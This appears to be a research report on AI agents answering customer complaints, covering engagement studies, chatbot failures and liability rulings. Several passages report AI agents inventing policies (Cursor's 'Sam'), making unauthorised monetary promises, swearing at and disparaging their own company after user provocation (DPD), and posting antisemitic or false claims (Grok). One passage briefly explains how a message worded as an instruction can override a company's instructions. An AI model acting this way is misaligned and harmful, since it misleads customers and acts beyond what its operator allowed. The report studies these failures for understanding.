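Their larger field study suggests that hiding comments helped more than replying to them. A money-transfer company used the same software on an advertisement on Trustpilot, and the share of clicks that led to a completed registration rose from 1.67% in the five months before to 1.94% in the five months after. Over the same period, the share of comments that got a reply fell from 22% to 20%, while the share the company hid rose from 10% to 46%. More replies can't explain the improvement, although faster or better ones might.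 A before-and-after comparison also can't rule out an unrelated change in 2021.

Park and De Freitas tested the effects of replying to comments and hiding abusive ones separately in a scenario experiment. They showed 398 people, nearly all women, an invented hair dryer advertisement, with or without the brand's replies and with or without abusive comments. Hiding the abuse raised people's stated likelihood of clicking "Shop now" from 37 to 47 on a 100-point scale. The brand's replies made no clear difference, and a repeat with 2,485 people had the same result.

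The brand replied only to fans, so this result doesn't show that replies are useless to onlookers. Someone who reads "So glad you love it!" under a compliment learns very little about how the company treats a customer with a broken hair dryer. The experiment didn't include replies to unhappy customers, which mattered most in the restaurant trial.

Hiding criticism also hurts a brand if onlookers find out. When the page revealed attacks on the brand that the company had hidden, people's likelihood of clicking was 38, compared with 45 when the company had left the attacks visible. Hiding obscenities unrelated to the brand didn't have this effect. Answering a fair complaint is safer than hiding it, because the answer is already public.

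Other studies observe AI replies on social networks directly, but the AI doesn't speak for a company. On the Chinese platform Weibo, a bot called CommentRobot comments on ordinary users' posts. INFORMS's *Research Finds AI-Powered Bots Increase Social Media Post Engagement* (2025) reports that posts with a bot comment received 23% more comments and 11% more likes. Other users often talked to one another rather than to the bot, so its comment seems to have mostly started conversations, which a brand responding to a complaint may not want.

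Weibo also lets influencers use an AI agent that answers comments in their name, with a visible "AI Agent" tag. *When Influencers Delegate Replies*, by Yang Gao, who also worked on the Southwest study, and three colleagues, found that people who got such a reply commented more on the influencer's later posts than people who got no reply. The study measured the effect on recipients rather than onlookers, but what else recipients could see mattered, as the effect was larger when few AI replies appeared under the same post. *Do AI replies help influencers engage with their audience?* (Levitt, 2026) reports that the influencers' agents answered only about 5% of comments, and Gao thinks that answering everyone would make an influencer look desperate. A shop that answers every complaint is more likely to look conscientious. The effect was also weaker for more commercial influencers, who most resemble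 brands.

People on X often call on the chatbot Grok in the middle of an argument. Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) analysed more than a million posts from such threads in *@GrokSet* and found that Grok's replies drew 8.3% fewer likes and 37.5% fewer replies than people's replies in the same conversation. They see this as a sign that users treat Grok as a tool rather than an equal. Another possible explanation is that a factual answer ends the discussion, which a company would want when it answers a complaint.

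An experiment that randomly showed some people a company's AI replies, others its employees' replies and others none would settle the matter. In *Social Media Comments*, Donati and Song (2026) used the same method, with Meta's own testing system, to vary which comments a million Facebook users could see under posts about racial justice. Measuring the effect on purchases would be expensive because purchases are so rare. At the rate in Park and De Freitas's unmanaged campaign, each group would need roughly 14 million people for an 80% chance of detecting a 20% difference in purchases. Measuring visits to the company's website would require far fewer people.

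## Do automated replies solve problems, and what happens when they fail?

AI makes company replies faster, but there is much less evidence that it solves more problems. In the largest field experiment, AI suggestions raised customers' ratings without reducing how often they came back with the same problem. Both main experiments took place in private chats, where AI drafted messages and employees decided what to send. The evidence on response times comes from Facebook and Twitter, but from a period when employees probably wrote nearly all the replies.

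### What a quick reply is worth

An AI brand agent can reply within seconds to a customer who was sent two left boots, but the customer still has to wait for a replacement. Istanbulluoglu (2017), in *Complaint handling on social media*, surveyed 422 people who had complained to a company on Facebook or Twitter and received an answer. A third got their first reply within an hour. Of the 58% who needed several messages, only 7% got the final reply within an hour, and 20% waited more than two days.

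The paper reports that people expected a reply within one to three hours on Twitter and three to six hours on Facebook, but the difference was probably smaller. Respondents chose from seven time bands, where band 2 was one to three hours and band 3 was three to six. The average answer was 2.78 for Twitter and 3.32 for Facebook, so both are closest to band 3. Customers on both platforms expected a reply within a few hours, and they may well have become less patient since.

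Respondents also gave separate ratings for how the company handled their complaint and how satisfied they were with the outcome. The paper's figures imply the following shares of the variation in satisfaction with handling, after allowing for the other factors in each analysis.

| Factor | Analysis of first reply | Analysis of final reply |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the outcome | 63% | 65% |
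| Response time, main analysis | 7% | 8% |
| Response time, second analysis | 1% | 2% |

Istanbulluoglu concludes from the main analysis that faster first and final replies both raise satisfaction, but that analysis seems to contain a mistake. Testing whether seven time bands differ from one another uses six degrees of freedom, and the paper reports seven. This suggests that the software tested whether the bands' averages were zero, which would not show whether speed affects satisfaction. The second analysis, which also accounted for why people had complained, has the right number and found no statistically significant effect of response time.

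So the survey is weak evidence that speed matters, although customers probably care about it at least a little. The outcome clearly matters more, but 63% is too high an estimate of its importance, because someone who is pleased with a refund will probably rate the company's handling well too, even if it was poor.

AI's most obvious advantage is therefore a quick acknowledgement, which seems to be the less important part of the service. It can even annoy customers who feel the company is passing them along, and Istanbulluoglu advises companies to personalise it. A reply within four seconds that only says the shop has received her message helps Dana very little.

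### AI suggestions at a meal-delivery company

*Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats*, by Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas, reports the best-known experiment on AI in customer chats. The experiment ran from December 2020 to November 2021 at a company that sells weekly meal subscriptions. The company gave 138 employees a tool that suggested replies during live chats, and they could use a suggestion or write their own message. It switched the tool on for different employees on randomly chosen dates, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting. They analysed 256,934 conversations.

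Employees with the tool answered about 22% faster. Inexperienced staff gained the most, and Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* reports that a brand-new employee would answer about 70% faster. Customers' last messages were more positive by 0.45 points on a scale with a maximum of 2. Sentiment in chats with the tool rose by 1.17 points from the first message to the last, so most of that rise would probably have happened without the tool.

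The true effects may be somewhat smaller. The main method partly compares employees who have just received the tool with employees who already have it, which can distort the result if the effect changes over time. When the researchers instead averaged separate estimates for each group of employees that started using the tool on the same day, the speed gain was about 16% and the sentiment gain was 0.28 points, both still clearly above zero.

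Reply speed and customer sentiment don't show whether the company solved the problem. The researchers used a language model to label every employee message for whether it showed empathy, gave information or offered a solution. Conversations in which more messages showed empathy ended much more positively (0.38 points per standard deviation), but those in which more messages offered solutions ended only slightly more positively (0.08 points). Customers usually end a chat by thanking the employee, and they may do so before they know whether a refund will arrive. The model also labeled slightly too many messages as empathetic.

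The tool helped less when customers were complaining about the same thing again. Its estimated effect on sentiment was about 0.26 points for repeat complaints, compared with 0.41 points when customers wanted to cancel. The Harvard summary overstates this difference by saying sentiment "barely improved" for repeat complaints, but its explanation is convincing. One customer kept getting the wrong meals because of problems at a new fulfilment centre. The AI could help the employee explain the problem, and the company offered credit, but the customer replied that this was "not a solution".

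Employees answered the customers in both groups, so the experiment can't show that helping employees with AI works better than automation alone, although the same summary says the research shows this.

### Higher ratings, but just as many repeat contacts

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger and stricter experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company. It included 5,940 employees who handled complaints about refunds, exchanges and late deliveries on Alibaba's shopping platform Taobao and had worked there for less than a year. For four weeks in early 2024, a randomly chosen half of them had an assistant, built on Alibaba's Qwen language models, that suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it.

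The assistant had no detectable effect on how many customers came back with the same problem within three days. But employees with access to it identified problems 7.9% faster, finished chats 1.1% sooner and received ratings 0.04 points higher on a five-point scale. The time savings are tiny, about three seconds in identifying the problem and five seconds in a chat that lasts nearly eight minutes.

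One reason is that employees used a suggestion in only about a fifth of their chats. The researchers estimate that actually using the assistant cut the time to identify a problem by 28% and raised ratings by 0.18 points, but had no clear effect on repeat contacts.

Customers rated the service when the chat ended, so many did so before they knew whether the promised fix would happen. For example, a customer might give five stars on Monday after an employee politely promises that a courier will collect a broken kettle on Tuesday, then return on Wednesday because nobody came. Customers rated only about 15% of chats, and those who did may not be typical.

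The fifth of employees with the highest earlier ratings did worse with the assistant. Their ratings fell, and more of their customers got in touch again, both within ten minutes and within three days. These employees often handle several chats at once, and when they used the assistant, they spent longer in other chats before returning to a given one. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted a routine that had worked well. This explanation fits the figures but is hard to prove.

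An earlier study of technical support at a software company, which Ni and colleagues discuss, had a similar result. AI suggestions helped employees solve more problems per hour but made little difference to the share of problems they solved. The tools may still be worth having, because faster employees can serve more customers.

None of this shows how often a current AI agent working alone solves a problem. At Taobao, a chatbot answered customers first and employees took over when it couldn't help, so the employees' results don't measure how often the chatbot succeeded. Today's agents are much more capable than the systems in these experiments and can often look up an order themselves. They probably solve many routine requests, such as tracking a parcel. It is much less certain how well they handle disputed refunds, which depends partly on what the company lets them do.

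### How a company can count a failure as "resolved"

Vendors like to advertise the share of conversations their agents resolve, but that number means little without the rule behind it. Suppose 100 customers contact a shop's AI agent:

- 40 get their problem solved.
- 15 think it is solved but come back within three days.
- 25 give up.
- 20 ask for an employee and reach one.

| What the shop counts as resolved | Rate |
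|---|---|
| No employee took part | 80% |
| No employee took part and the customer didn't come back within three days | 65% |
| The agent solved the problem | 40% |

The first rule counts all 25 customers who gave up as successes. The second is stricter but still counts them, because people who give up don't come back either. The shop can also raise its figure by leaving out the 20 customers who reached an employee, arguing that the agent was never meant to handle them. The 40 solved problems are then 50% of the remaining 80.

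Repeat contacts are a better measure of whether a problem was solved than closed chats. In the Alibaba study, about 38% of chats led to another contact about the same problem within three days, so counting every closed chat as solved would have greatly overstated the success rate. But counting every repeat contact as a failure can understate it, since some customers who return only want to know when their refund will arrive. Tracking repeat contacts can also miss failures when customers switch channels. If a customer gives up on direct messages and phones the shop, software that tracks only messages will count her as satisfied.

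Silence is especially hard to interpret. In one chat at the meal company, an employee asked whether the customer needed anything else, got no answer and closed the conversation. Customers there rarely left without replying, so this probably didn't affect the results much. Customers on social media often stop replying, as the Southwest study showed. Dana might ignore the agent's last message because her boot is on its way, or because she has decided to buy her next pair elsewhere.

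The shop could avoid most of this guesswork by checking its own records. If it promised Dana a right boot, it can see whether the warehouse sent one and the courier delivered it, then ask her whether it fits. That takes longer than counting closed chats, which may be why companies prefer to count chats.

### Whom customers blame

In experiments, people held the company more responsible for a chatbot's failure than for an employee's. This makes sense because an employee may be having a bad day, whereas the company chose the chatbot and decided what it could do.

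People blame the chatbot almost as much as the customer, even when the customer caused the problem. In a 2023 experiment, participants read a chat in which a customer ordering a pizza gave the delivery address as "to my home" and the chatbot couldn't find it. They rated responsibility from 1 (the customer) to 7 (the chatbot), and the average was 3.56, close to the middle. When the customer had given a proper street address, the average rose only to 4.69.

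### Angry customers and human-like chatbots

A human name and face can make a chatbot's failure worse if the customer is already angry. *Blame the Bot* (Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues, 2022) begins with an analysis of 461,689 chatbot sessions at a mobile phone company in one European country, from September 2016 to August 2017. The chatbot had a woman's name, a cartoon face and a profile page listing her likes and dislikes. The researchers counted how many times customers typed the name, as a sign of how far they treated the chatbot as human, and measured anger by the share of angry words in their messages.

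Among angry customers, those who used the chatbot's name more were less satisfied. Hadi (2019), one of the researchers, describes this as a drastic negative effect of making the chatbot human-like, and says it made other customers more satisfied. But all the customers used the same chatbot, so the data can't show how a less human one would have affected their satisfaction. Customers may also have used the name because they were annoyed. Someone who writes "No, Emma, that is NOT what I asked" may be angry because the chatbot has just failed for the third time. The researchers adjusted for the software's estimate of how well it had understood each message, but that estimate can be wrong. Customers rated only 7.5% of the sessions.

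The four experiments that followed are better evidence because the researchers varied both the customer's anger and how human the chatbot seemed. Angry participants were less satisfied with a human-like chatbot than with a plain one. They also thought less of the company and were less inclined to buy from it. Participants who weren't angry slightly preferred the human-like version.

The researchers argue that a human-like chatbot raises expectations it can't meet, and that angry people are quicker to punish the company for the disappointment. Two of their results support this. A human-like chatbot didn't lower angry people's opinion of the company when it solved the problem, or when they expected less from it in the first place. A more capable AI agent should therefore cause less of this harm because it disappoints fewer people, but its fluent writing may also raise expectations further.

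*When Humanlike Chatbots Miss the Mark in Customer Service Interactions* (2021), by the same team, suggests that companies that want to keep a friendly character play down its abilities. It gives the example of Slack's chatbot, which introduces itself as "just a bot". This could also be a sensible way to tell users they are dealing with AI, although it may not give them much confidence in the agent.

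In other experiments, however, customers were more likely to avoid a brand after a less human-like chatbot failed. Perhaps a pleasant character makes people more patient if they start out calm, but not if they arrive angry. Most people who complain in public are probably closer to the angry group, so a plain agent seems safer for complaints.

### What an agent should say after a mistake

After a misunderstanding, a chatbot can ask the customer to rephrase or to be patient with its limits. The 2023 research that included the pizza order tested both. The researchers first typed random letters into 101 chatbots in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Of the 74 that accepted free text, 34 asked the user to rephrase and 12 asked for patience. Most of the others only said they hadn't understood.

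In the first experiment, 178 people imagined asking a chatbot about a camera and getting an error on the third question. Their average satisfaction was 2.93 out of 7 if the chatbot asked them to rephrase, 2.60 if it asked for understanding and 1.79 if it only reported the error. The difference between the first two could easily be due to chance. All three scores are poor, so a well-written error message makes a failure less annoying but doesn't make up for it.

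Asking for understanding made the chatbot seem warmer, while suggesting a solution made it seem more competent. Perceived competence was more closely linked to satisfaction than perceived warmth was.

A second experiment with 237 people tested a chatbot that failed twice to book a restaurant table. The request for understanding still made it seem warmer, but asking the customer to rephrase no longer made it seem competent. The researchers conclude that the request for understanding works better after a second failure. Yet average satisfaction and willingness to use the chatbot again were higher when it asked the customer to rephrase, so this conclusion is doubtful. If the chatbot got the booking right on the second attempt, the wording of its earlier message no longer made a difference.

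In the third experiment, which used a pizza order, asking customers to rephrase made the chatbot seem more competent if the customer had caused the problem, but not if the chatbot had. If Dana's post was clear and the agent missed the sarcasm, the agent shouldn't ask her to rephrase it.

These were imagined chats with an older kind of failure, in which the chatbot admitted it was stuck. A language model is more likely to give a confident wrong answer, so the customer has to spot the mistake first. It may tell Dana that she can exchange her boots within 60 days when the limit is 30. Asking for her patience won't fix this, so the agent needs to withdraw the wrong answer, give the right one and say whether the shop will honour the 60 days.

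### Handing the customer to an employee

A company can set its agent to hand a conversation to a person when the customer asks for one, when the agent has failed twice, when the customer is getting angrier, or when the case needs a decision the agent isn't allowed to make, such as a large refund. Some software also estimates how well it has understood each message, as the phone company's chatbot did, and a low score can trigger a handover. These estimates won't catch every mistake, so a customer's protest should count for more than a high score.

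Some experiments have found that people react more favourably when a chatbot corrects its own mistake than when an employee steps in. If the agent has sent Dana the wrong link, she would presumably rather get the right one than wait for someone to read the conversation. The case for an employee is stronger when the agent has failed repeatedly or can't provide the remedy.

At the meal company, some customers reached an employee after a chatbot had failed to understand them. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, these customers suspected they were still talking to a chatbot if the employee answered very quickly, and longer delays went with better sentiment. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's main results because the company randomised who got the AI tool, not how long employees waited. Slower replies may also have been more careful, which could explain the better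 sentiment.

Deliberately making customers wait would be an odd solution. Zhang and Narayandas also propose telling the customer that an employee is now replying and that AI is only offering suggestions. An employee can show this just as well by mentioning something specific from the earlier conversation. The handover also shouldn't lead to a long silence, during which a chatbot like TikTok's might start answering again.

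To answer properly, the employee needs more than a transcript. Taobao's employees see a panel with the customer's contact details, order history and earlier contacts. In Dana's case, the shop should also pass on a short summary of what the AI agent has tried, whether it has confirmed her identity and, above all, anything it has promised. Otherwise she may have to give her order number twice, or the employee may refuse the refund the agent has just offered her. The summary should link to the original messages, because AI can get a summary wrong too.

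Customers also have to know how to reach a person. One message in the meal company's chats told them to type "agent" if the suggested articles didn't help. A company that hides this option may appear to improve its results. In the example of 100 customers, 20 asked for an employee. If the shop hid the option and half of those 20 gave up, the share of conversations without an employee would rise from 80% to 90%. The agent would still have solved only 40 problems, and ten customers would have missed out on an employee's help.

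## What are the risks for companies and customers, and who is liable?

Judging by the few rulings so far, a company is usually responsible for what its AI brand agent tells customers. A Canadian tribunal and several German courts have rejected the argument that the software was to blame for a false statement rather than the company. The law on promises is less settled, and one Chinese court ruled that a chatbot's promise of money was not binding. Most of these cases began in website chats or AI apps, and only one concerned a public reply on a social network.

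### How replies go wrong

An AI agent can invent a policy because a language model generates a likely answer even when its documents don't contain one. In April 2025, a fault in the coding software Cursor kept logging customers out when they switched computers. One of them emailed support, and an AI agent called "Sam" replied that a new policy limited each subscription to one device. No such policy existed. The customer posted about it on Reddit, where others said they were cancelling, and a co-founder of the company apologised.

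Giving a chatbot correct documents reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. On 3 April 2025, someone asked the chatbot on the website of Aesthetify, a German cosmetic clinic, whether its two best-known doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot said yes and offered an appointment, but neither doctor has that qualification. Its next two answers gave them specialist titles that don't exist in Germany. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, has published the judgment in the case that followed. The clinic's website had never called the two men specialists, and the clinic said the chatbot had been trained only on its web pages and FAQs. The website at some point advertised other doctors' specialist qualifications, so the model may have wrongly attributed these to the two men.

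An agent can also promise something nobody has arranged. A model can write "your right boot is on its way", but the boot ships only if the software also places an order with the warehouse. An extreme example involved a general AI app in China, not a brand agent. In June 2025, a user challenged the app about a university campus it had made up. According to Sixth Tone, a news site, the app promised him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong and suggested he sue, which he did. Most false promises are less conspicuous, and customers find out only when the parcel doesn't come.

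An agent can leak private details when it replies in a public thread as if it were a private chat. Suppose Dana, the customer with two left boots, asks under her own post where her replacement is. The agent looks up the order and replies with her correct home address, which everyone can now read. Telling the agent not to mention addresses may not be enough, because models sometimes fail to follow instructions. A safer design withholds order data from the model whenever its reply will be public.

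The clearest penalties for such leaks were for replies that people presumably wrote. In 2022, New Vision Dental, a California dental practice, agreed to pay $23,000 to settle a federal privacy case over Yelp replies that revealed patients' details. AI could repeat this mistake on a larger scale. Villanova and Mousavi found that AI replies to health-care reviews sometimes repeated medical details, and a patient who mentions a treatment in a review hasn't given the provider permission to confirm it.

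Some users deliberately provoke an agent. In January 2024, the parcel company DPD's chatbot failed to help Ashley Beauchamp find a delivery. He asked it to swear and to write a poem about how useless it was, and it did both. It also called DPD the worst delivery firm in the world. The chat was private, but his screenshots spread widely on X. DPD blamed a system update and switched off the AI part of the chatbot.

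When an agent replies publicly, any embarrassing text appears on the company's own account, so users don't need a screenshot to expose it. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on X, posted antisemitic replies, and Elon Musk said it had been too eager to please users. Users can manipulate these agents because the model processes the company's instructions and the customer's message together, so a message worded as an instruction can override the company's. A filter for swear words would miss embarrassing replies that contain none, such as a polite poem about late parcels.

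In a crisis, an agent that handles each post separately can miss what connects them. In 2012, a man wrote that the US insurer Progressive had opposed his family in court after a driver killed his sister. Progressive's Twitter account then sent the same prepared statement of sympathy to one critic after another, which made people angrier. An AI brand agent would vary the wording, but if nobody has told it about a fatal accident, it might answer a question about the accident with a cheerful apology for late deliveries.

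Access to live posts doesn't solve this, because early posts are often wrong. Grok can draw on posts on X, but after the Bondi Beach shooting in December 2025 it misidentified the man who had disarmed one of the attackers. A company could instead pause automatic public replies whenever the number of posts mentioning it jumps. That rule works even if the software can't identify the cause.

Fraudsters can exploit public complaints without accessing the company's systems. In 2023, The Guardian described a man who complained to Booking.com on X about a refund. A fake support account asked for his phone number, and the fraudsters later told him to download an app to receive his money. He became suspicious and noticed a stray hyphen in the account's name.

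The fraud works because it resembles good service. Real companies also apologise in public and then ask the customer to continue in private, so Dana can't recognise a fake from the request alone. Fraudsters can also use AI to write fluent replies easily, and they can ignore the platform's rules on automation. The real agent has one advantage, its speed. If it answers first, from the account Dana tagged, a later message from a stranger should look odd. It can also tell her that the shop will never ask her to install an app or share a password.

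### Reported failures and actual failures

These cases don't show how often AI brand agents fail, because they became known through a customer's screenshot, an organisation's lawsuit or a journalist who found the story amusing. A chatbot that swears is more likely to make the news than one that gives the wrong returns deadline, although the wrong deadline may cost customers more. Few customers will report an agent that refunds them too much.

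Public databases of AI incidents have the same problem, because counting their entries would mostly measure what reaches the news. The Aesthetify case is a single entry in one of them, OECD's *German Court Holds Doctors Liable for AI Chatbot's False Medical Claims* (2026). But the chatbot gave one person false answers to all three of their questions, and there is no record of how many patients received similar answers.

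There seems to be no reliable figure for the share of public AI replies that contain a serious error. But agents answer so many customers that even a very low rate would produce many errors. At a rate of 0.1%, a million replies would include 1,000 with serious errors.

A team of employees that makes mistakes in 0.5% of its replies but writes only 50,000 will make 250 errors. The agent has one-fifth the team's error rate but makes four times as many errors. If one in every 200 affected customers posts a screenshot, the public will see five mistaken replies from the agent and about one from an employee, and could easily conclude that the agent is less accurate.

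Rare errors are also hard to find before launch. If a shop tests its agent on 500 typical questions and the true error rate is 0.1%, there is about a 61% chance (0.999^500) that every answer will be correct. The shop would need about 3,000 correct answers in a row to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. Even then, it would learn little about how the agent responds to customers who try to make it fail.

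This calculation treats errors as independent, but an agent's errors often have a common cause. All 1,000 wrong replies might concern the same rule on returning sale items. The shop could then correct them all by fixing one document, but until it did, 1,000 customers would have the same false promise in writing.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a company's liability for its chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, Canada. The case concerned a chat on the airline's website, not social media.

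Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. It replied that passengers who had "already travelled" could apply within 90 days of the date their ticket was issued. The words "bereavement fares" linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel was completed. Moffatt didn't open it, according to Lerners, a Canadian law firm.

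Moffatt bought full-price flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied for the reduced fare on 17 November. The airline refused. In February 2023, one of its employees admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides couldn't agree on a refund.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He considered the chatbot part of the airline's website, so the airline was as responsible for its answers as for the information on any page of the site.

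That alone didn't decide the case. Moffatt had to prove negligent misrepresentation, a legal claim with five parts:

- The company owed the customer a duty of care. Rivers found that it did, because Air Canada was selling Moffatt a service.
- Its statement was untrue or misleading. The airline's own page contradicted the chatbot.
- It was careless. Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.
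- The customer reasonably relied on the statement. Air Canada pointed to the linked page, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another.
- The customer lost money as a result. Moffatt would not have flown at such short notice at the full fare.

Air Canada also relied on its contract terms, but didn't give the tribunal a copy of the relevant ones, so that defence failed.

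An employee had told Moffatt by phone that the reduced fare would be about C$380 each way. Rivers accepted that figure and added taxes and charges. The table shows his calculation with the sums corrected.

| | Vancouver to Toronto | Toronto to Vancouver | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moffatt paid | C$794.98 | C$845.38 | C$1,640.36 |
| Price with the reduced fare | C$464.23 | C$505.25 | C$969.48 |
| Difference | C$330.75 | C$340.13 | C$670.88 |

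The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees.

An employee may have written the chatbot's misleading answer in advance, although people often cite the case as an example of AI making things up. The conversation took place before the release of ChatGPT, and Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked. The reasoning applies either way, because Rivers held the company responsible whether information came from "a static page or a chatbot".

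### How far the decision reaches

The tribunal can award at most C$5,000 in a small claim, and courts don't have to follow its decisions. In a message to a mailing list of legal scholars, Hedley (2024) called *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis, though he expected many similar cases. National Magazine, which covers Canadian law, also doubted that small-claims cases would settle the rules on AI and corporate liability.

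The criticism is fair. Rivers said that damages should put Moffatt in the position they would have been in without the false statement, and he accepted that without it Moffatt wouldn't have taken those flights at full price. Yet he awarded the discount the chatbot had described, which comes close to enforcing the chatbot's promise. He could have better justified the same sum by reasoning that a correct answer would have led Moffatt to ask for the reduced fare before travelling, but he didn't. He also didn't discuss Moffatt's applying the day before the flight home, when the journey wasn't yet complete.

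No later Canadian ruling seems to have applied the decision to another company's agent, but its main idea has support elsewhere. In May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered Aesthetify to stop making the false claims about its doctors. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) compares the two cases and describes signs of a trend, but the German court based its ruling on German unfair competition law.

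Aesthetify argued that its chatbot worked autonomously, so no person had decided to make the statements. The court replied that the clinic had chosen to use the chatbot and could control it, as the clinic's later changes showed. After the consumer association complained, the clinic instructed the chatbot to answer questions about specialists neutrally and added a filter that blocked the German word for "specialist". The judges thought the clinic could have made these changes before launch, since they had been easy.

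This ruling is stricter than *Moffatt* in one respect, because the consumer association didn't have to show that the clinic had been careless or that any patient had lost money. The clinic has to pay the court costs and €260 plus interest for the association's warning letter, and it could be fined up to €250,000 for each further breach. It also couldn't shift responsibility to the firm that built the chatbot, although a company in that position might be able to recover its costs from the supplier under their contract. DLA Piper describes the two doctors as liable, but the order is against their company.

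The court also treated statements by chatbots and social bots in general as the operator's own commercial conduct. That would cover an AI brand agent on Facebook or X. The court left open whether a company is liable when a user provokes a false answer with a loaded question, so the ruling doesn't settle a case like DPD's. According to the law firm CMS, the judgment wasn't final in June 2026 because the court had allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

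The closest case to a company's public reply on social media concerned Grok, xAI's chatbot. On 6 August 2025, it answered a user on X with a list of organisations that supposedly depended on state money. The reply, quoted in an order by Hamburg's regional court (LG Hamburg), claimed that Campact, a campaigning group, got a large share of its funds from the federal government. In September the court provisionally banned xAI from repeating the claim.

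According to Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)*, the judges found that xAI had adopted a statement as its own by presenting it on an account it ran. By that reasoning, a shop would also be responsible if its agent publicly accused a courier of theft. But the order was provisional, and xAI did not try to prove the statement true, so the court heard little argument about whether it was.

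In May 2026, a regional court in Munich banned Google from making certain claims about a business in its AI search summaries (LG München I, 2026). *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reports that the judges treated the summaries as Google's own content, not as a list of other people's pages.

The main contrary ruling is about the Chinese app's promise of 100,000 yuan. The user sued the app's developer for 9,999 yuan. The Hangzhou Internet Court rejected his claim in January 2026, and neither side appealed. City News Service quotes the court as finding that AI cannot make "legally recognized expressions of intent". The promise therefore wasn't an offer from the developer.

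A Chinese shop may still be liable for its agent's promises. The defendant in that case had built a general AI app, and the promise didn't concern anything it had sold the user. A shop, by contrast, chooses to let its agent discuss refunds, and it profits from the sales the agent helps to make. Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, expects Chinese courts to demand more care from companies that have more control and gain more commercially. She also stresses that the court considered whether the developer was at fault, and that clear warnings to users count in a developer's favour.

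Warnings about chatbot errors may help companies less in Germany. Aesthetify argued that people know chatbots make mistakes and check what they say. The Hamm judges replied that many consumers particularly trust computers because they think machines make fewer errors than people. The judges cited no evidence, and their claim fits poorly with surveys in which customers doubt that AI service works. But someone can dislike dealing with a chatbot and still believe its answer to a simple factual question.

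The United States had no comparable decision as of June 2026, according to DLA Piper. But California's AB 316, passed in 2025, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The company can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was partly to blame.

If an employee approved the reply, the company has an even weaker case for blaming the software. Suppose Dana's shop accepts returns for 30 days, but an AI-assisted reply tells her she has 60, and she sends the boots back on day 45. She has a good claim under the reasoning in *Moffatt* if she waited because of that reply. If she had already missed the 30-day deadline when she read it, she lost nothing by relying on it. Because the boots are faulty, she may also have rights that don't depend on the shop's policy.

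### When a company must disclose AI

Disclosure laws differ most over AI-assisted replies, as the table shows. "Probably" means the answer is based on our reading of the law's wording, which courts don't seem to have tested.

| Rules | AI replies without approval | An employee approves the AI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Customer must be told | No notice needed if the employee properly reviews and sends it |
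| US federal law | No general duty to label, but deception is illegal | Same |
| California's bot law | Illegal to hide the bot to deceive a buyer | Probably not covered |
| China's labelling measures | Label generally needed | Label probably needed |

#### European Union

The EU AI Act's duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act, took effect on 27 July. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that the amendment gave companies more time to meet the rules for high-risk AI. The amendment didn't postpone the duty to inform customers.

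Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated text in a form that other software can detect. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, this was the only part of the article with a later deadline, which gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply. Readers can't see the marking, so it doesn't replace a notice. Even AI-assisted replies may need it, because the exemptions cover things like standard editing but not drafts that an employee approves.

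The European Commission (2026) adopted guidelines on the article in July. They cover AI bots on social networks and customer-support chatbots, but not simple rule-based answers such as a fixed "we're closed" message. There is an exception where the AI is obvious, but the Commission limits it to cases that leave "almost no doubt". A helpdesk chatbot whose replies might pass for a person's doesn't qualify.

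Under the guidelines, AI-assisted replies need no notice if employees have "properly reviewed" the AI's text and send it themselves as the main people in the conversation. It isn't enough that someone could step in. An employee who corrects a draft and sends it would meet this test, but one who approves forty drafts in five minutes might not. The guidelines don't specify how long a proper review takes.

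The Commission also rejects unclear notices, such as a generic reference to an "assistant" or a general statement that a service uses AI, as well as human-like representations that may mislead users. X's "Automated" label may therefore not be enough on its own, especially if employees write some of the account's replies, because it doesn't show which replies came from AI. An unlabelled AI agent with a human name, such as Tom, would be even harder to defend.

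One clear notice at the start is usually enough, but the guidelines list complaints handling among the riskier settings likely to need reminders. The agent must also disclose that it is AI when someone asks. These duties protect the person talking to it, so onlookers don't seem to have a separate right to a notice, although they would see one written into a public reply.

Article 50(1) places the duty on the AI system's provider. If a shop uses Meta's ready-made agent, the provider would normally be Meta. But a shop that has an agent built and runs it under its own name counts as the provider. Companies outside the EU are covered if people in the EU receive the agent's replies. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and national authorities handle most enforcement.

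A separate rule covers published text that informs the public about matters such as health or consumer safety. If an agent publicly answers a question about whether a recalled kettle can catch fire, the company may have to label the answer as AI-generated. It doesn't have to if a knowledgeable person has checked the substance, not just the spelling, and someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it.

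#### United States

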